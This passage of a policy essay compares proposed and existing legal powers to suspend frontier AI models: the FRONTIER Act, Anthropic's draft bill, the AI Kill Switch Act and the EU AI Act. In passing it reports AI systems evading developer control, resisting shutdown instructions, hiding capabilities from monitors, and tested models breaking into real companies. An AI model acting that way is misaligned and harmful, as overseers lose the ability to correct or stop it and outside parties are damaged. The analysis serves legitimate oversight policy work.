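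A developer would answer that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", and that the harm itself has to be close. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a hazardous waste case, the Supreme Court read "imminent" to require a threat that exists now, even if people feel its effects only later. This helps the Secretary, but waste already in the ground is easier to call a present threat than a model that someone might misuse. Judges would settle the question without deferring to the department, probably in the middle of an emergency.

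According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei feared in September 2026 that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet in the next six to twelve months. If the Secretary shared that fear about a particular model, and the law required only a present risk, the Secretary could act at once. But if the law required the harm itself to be close, a judge might well refuse to call something half a year away imminent.

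Congress could avoid the dispute by borrowing from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which treats a workplace danger as imminent if it could cause death or serious harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. The test compares how soon the harm could occur with how long it would take to remove the danger. If a developer needed six months to build adequate safeguards, a catastrophe that could happen in five months would be imminent and one two years away would not. A regulator would still have to estimate both periods, but it would be clear what had to be estimated.

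### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft of its own. According to CNA, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the same limits of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. This list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes.

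The larger difference is who decides. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains that the Commerce Department could not suspend a model itself, even after determining that the risk was imminent, but would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Similarly, under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger needs a court order to close the workplace if the employer refuses to act. Judges can issue such orders quickly, so this step need not cause much delay. But the judge would have to decide a highly technical question at the start, on evidence that specialists disagree about. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would instead review a decision the department had already explained.

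Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has a clear interest in a high bar, since it would be subject to the law it has drafted and is the only company to have undergone a forced suspension. The company told Reuters that the draft reflects policies it had published earlier in the year. In June, while complying with the order, it had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute.

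Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the House bill. States would lose some of their power over frontier developers in exchange for a federal power to stop those developers.

Neither proposal had become law by mid-October, when Congress was in recess until after the midterm elections. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted another bill on catastrophic risks. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, called it "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass this Congress.

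### A stop after an incident

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a different kind of bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, a requirement that the newer state bills had dropped. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a lesser restriction after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill would not let the Secretary act on a system's ability to cause harm alone.

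Some covered incidents are disasters, such as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The definition also covers a system that interferes with an instruction to shut down or hides its capabilities from a monitor, even if its developer catches it at once and no one is hurt. The bill could therefore let a government stop a lab well before a catastrophe, provided the model had already shown conduct of this kind. It would not let a government stop a lab over a model that had shown no such conduct but would help anyone make a pathogen.

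The definition also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. This is sensible for contained tests, where developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour. It is harder to apply to the July incidents, in which models being tested broke into real companies. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when a model reached the internet, or that the whole run was still a test. The printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, which may explain why it handles that case badly.

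A shutdown order would have no expiry date. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to the federal appeals court within 60 days, but the order would stay in force during the department's review. The fine for ignoring the order could reach $20 million a day. Lieu said that the bill would not slow companies' model development and does not cover open weights (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

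### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has been able to restrict frontier models since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained authority to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with certain duties, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

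The Act does not require the danger to be imminent. The Commission can require a provider to mitigate a risk only if its evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the Union. For a restriction or recall, the text requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, although EU law also requires it to be proportionate. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers suitable commitments, it can make them binding and close the matter.

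On paper, the Commission can therefore act earlier than an American official could under any of the three proposals. But its power is narrower, because withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop a company from training or using it in California.

| | Finding required | Who decides | What the order can stop | How the stop ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill) | A present or impending catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough at first | Commerce Secretary | Development, deployment or internal use, wholly or in part | Lapses after at most 45 days, or 90 for a final order, which the Secretary can renew; ends earlier if the risk passes |
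| **Anthropic's draft** | A foreseeable and imminent risk from one of three causes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release or use | When the court lifts its order |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** (bill) | A listed incident has occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | Operation of the model and access to it | No expiry; the Secretary or a court lifts the order |
| **EU AI Act** (in force) | Mitigation: serious and substantiated concern. Recall: necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Availability on the EU market | No fixed expiry; binding commitments can close the case |
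| **June 2026 order** | National security, with no published test | Commerce Department | Access by foreign nationals; in practice, everyone's | Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days |

### What would the stopped lab still have?

A capability threshold with a safety buffer stops a lab while its model is still too weak to do great harm. With a sixfold margin and improvements of 3x a year, the earlier formula gives the lab about 20 months before the model becomes dangerous. An imminence test, if it means that the harm must be close, stops the lab only when the margin is gone. To issue the order, the Secretary would have to find that the model could contribute to a catastrophe, so if the finding was right, every lab stopped this way would already have a dangerous model.

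Hubinger's argument that a stopped lab "shouldn't be dangerous" does not apply to a lab whose weights could be stolen. The order would end the danger from customers' use of the model and, if it covered internal use, from use by the lab's own staff and agents. But the weights would still exist, and the order would not bind anyone who stole them.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this poorly. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions storing a model, but the emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could allow some use on condition that the developer protected the weights better. But it is unclear what the Secretary could order if the developer stopped using the model and left it on a badly secured server. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company under an order to preserve the weights, which helps investigators but also keeps the model in existence.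 Anthropic's first scaling policy was more careful on this point because it provided for an immediate lockdown of the weights.

An emergency order also applies to only one developer. In Hubinger's plan, rivals stop when they reach the same threshold, but under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary would need a separate finding for each of them. A developer could fairly ask, as Anthropic did in June, why its model was an imminent danger when a competitor's equally capable one was still on sale. Without a good answer, the Secretary might lose in court. Acting against every similar model at once would come close to imposing the national pause that Akash asked about.

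### Why ask for so much before a stop?

A wrong order could be very expensive. Suppose that suspending a leading model for 90 days would cost its developer and customers $5 billion, and would prevent a $100 billion catastrophe if one were otherwise going to happen in that time. The suspension is worthwhile only if the chance of that catastrophe is above 5 percent. Tests of biological abilities, with intervals as wide as the wet-lab trial's, could seldom show that the chance is that high. A high bar protects companies and their customers from officials who overreact to weak evidence.

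A published test also limits abuse. The power to stop a lab would be very useful to a government that wanted to punish a company or favour its competitor. The administration that suspended Anthropic's models in June had banned the company from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA. This does not show that the June order was a reprisal, but because outsiders had no published test to compare the order with, the government could not easily show otherwise.

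That is a reason for a clear test more than for a late one. "Imminent" gives a hostile official wide discretion, particularly if a risk only has to be present. A narrower test, such as whether a model without safeguards guided novices through a listed task at twice the rate of a control group, would leave less discretion even though it would be met sooner. Notice, written reasons, a hearing and a judge can protect a company from an early order as well as from a late one, and an early order leaves more time for all of them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, lets the Secretary skip advance notice when the danger is close.

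The government should need a weaker finding to order a cheaper measure than to order a full suspension. In the example above, a classifier that cost $100 million and prevented the same catastrophe would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were 0.1 percent, one-fiftieth of the level that justified a suspension. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary choose a narrow restriction, for instance on certain users or uses, but requires the same finding of imminence as for stopping the model altogether.

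The bill already lets a verifier find that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, which could happen long before anyone thought a catastrophe imminent. That finding would suit less drastic orders. If the Under Secretary's rules made corrections mandatory at that point, the developer might have to add a safeguard, improve its security or delay a release, and the emergency power would be a last resort. If the rules left corrections to the developer, the government would have few options between receiving a bad report and declaring an emergency. Even with mandatory corrections, a verifier might miss the danger, and a smaller lab with a frontier model would have no verifier because the rules would cover only very large developers.

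Amodei's position on timing is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's draft. He has called on the whole industry to slow down, which would mean governments and companies acting before any particular model is an emergency. The draft would let a court stop a single model once an emergency was imminent. The two could work together if another law allowed earlier action, but the draft would also bar other federal agencies and officers from suspending a model's development.
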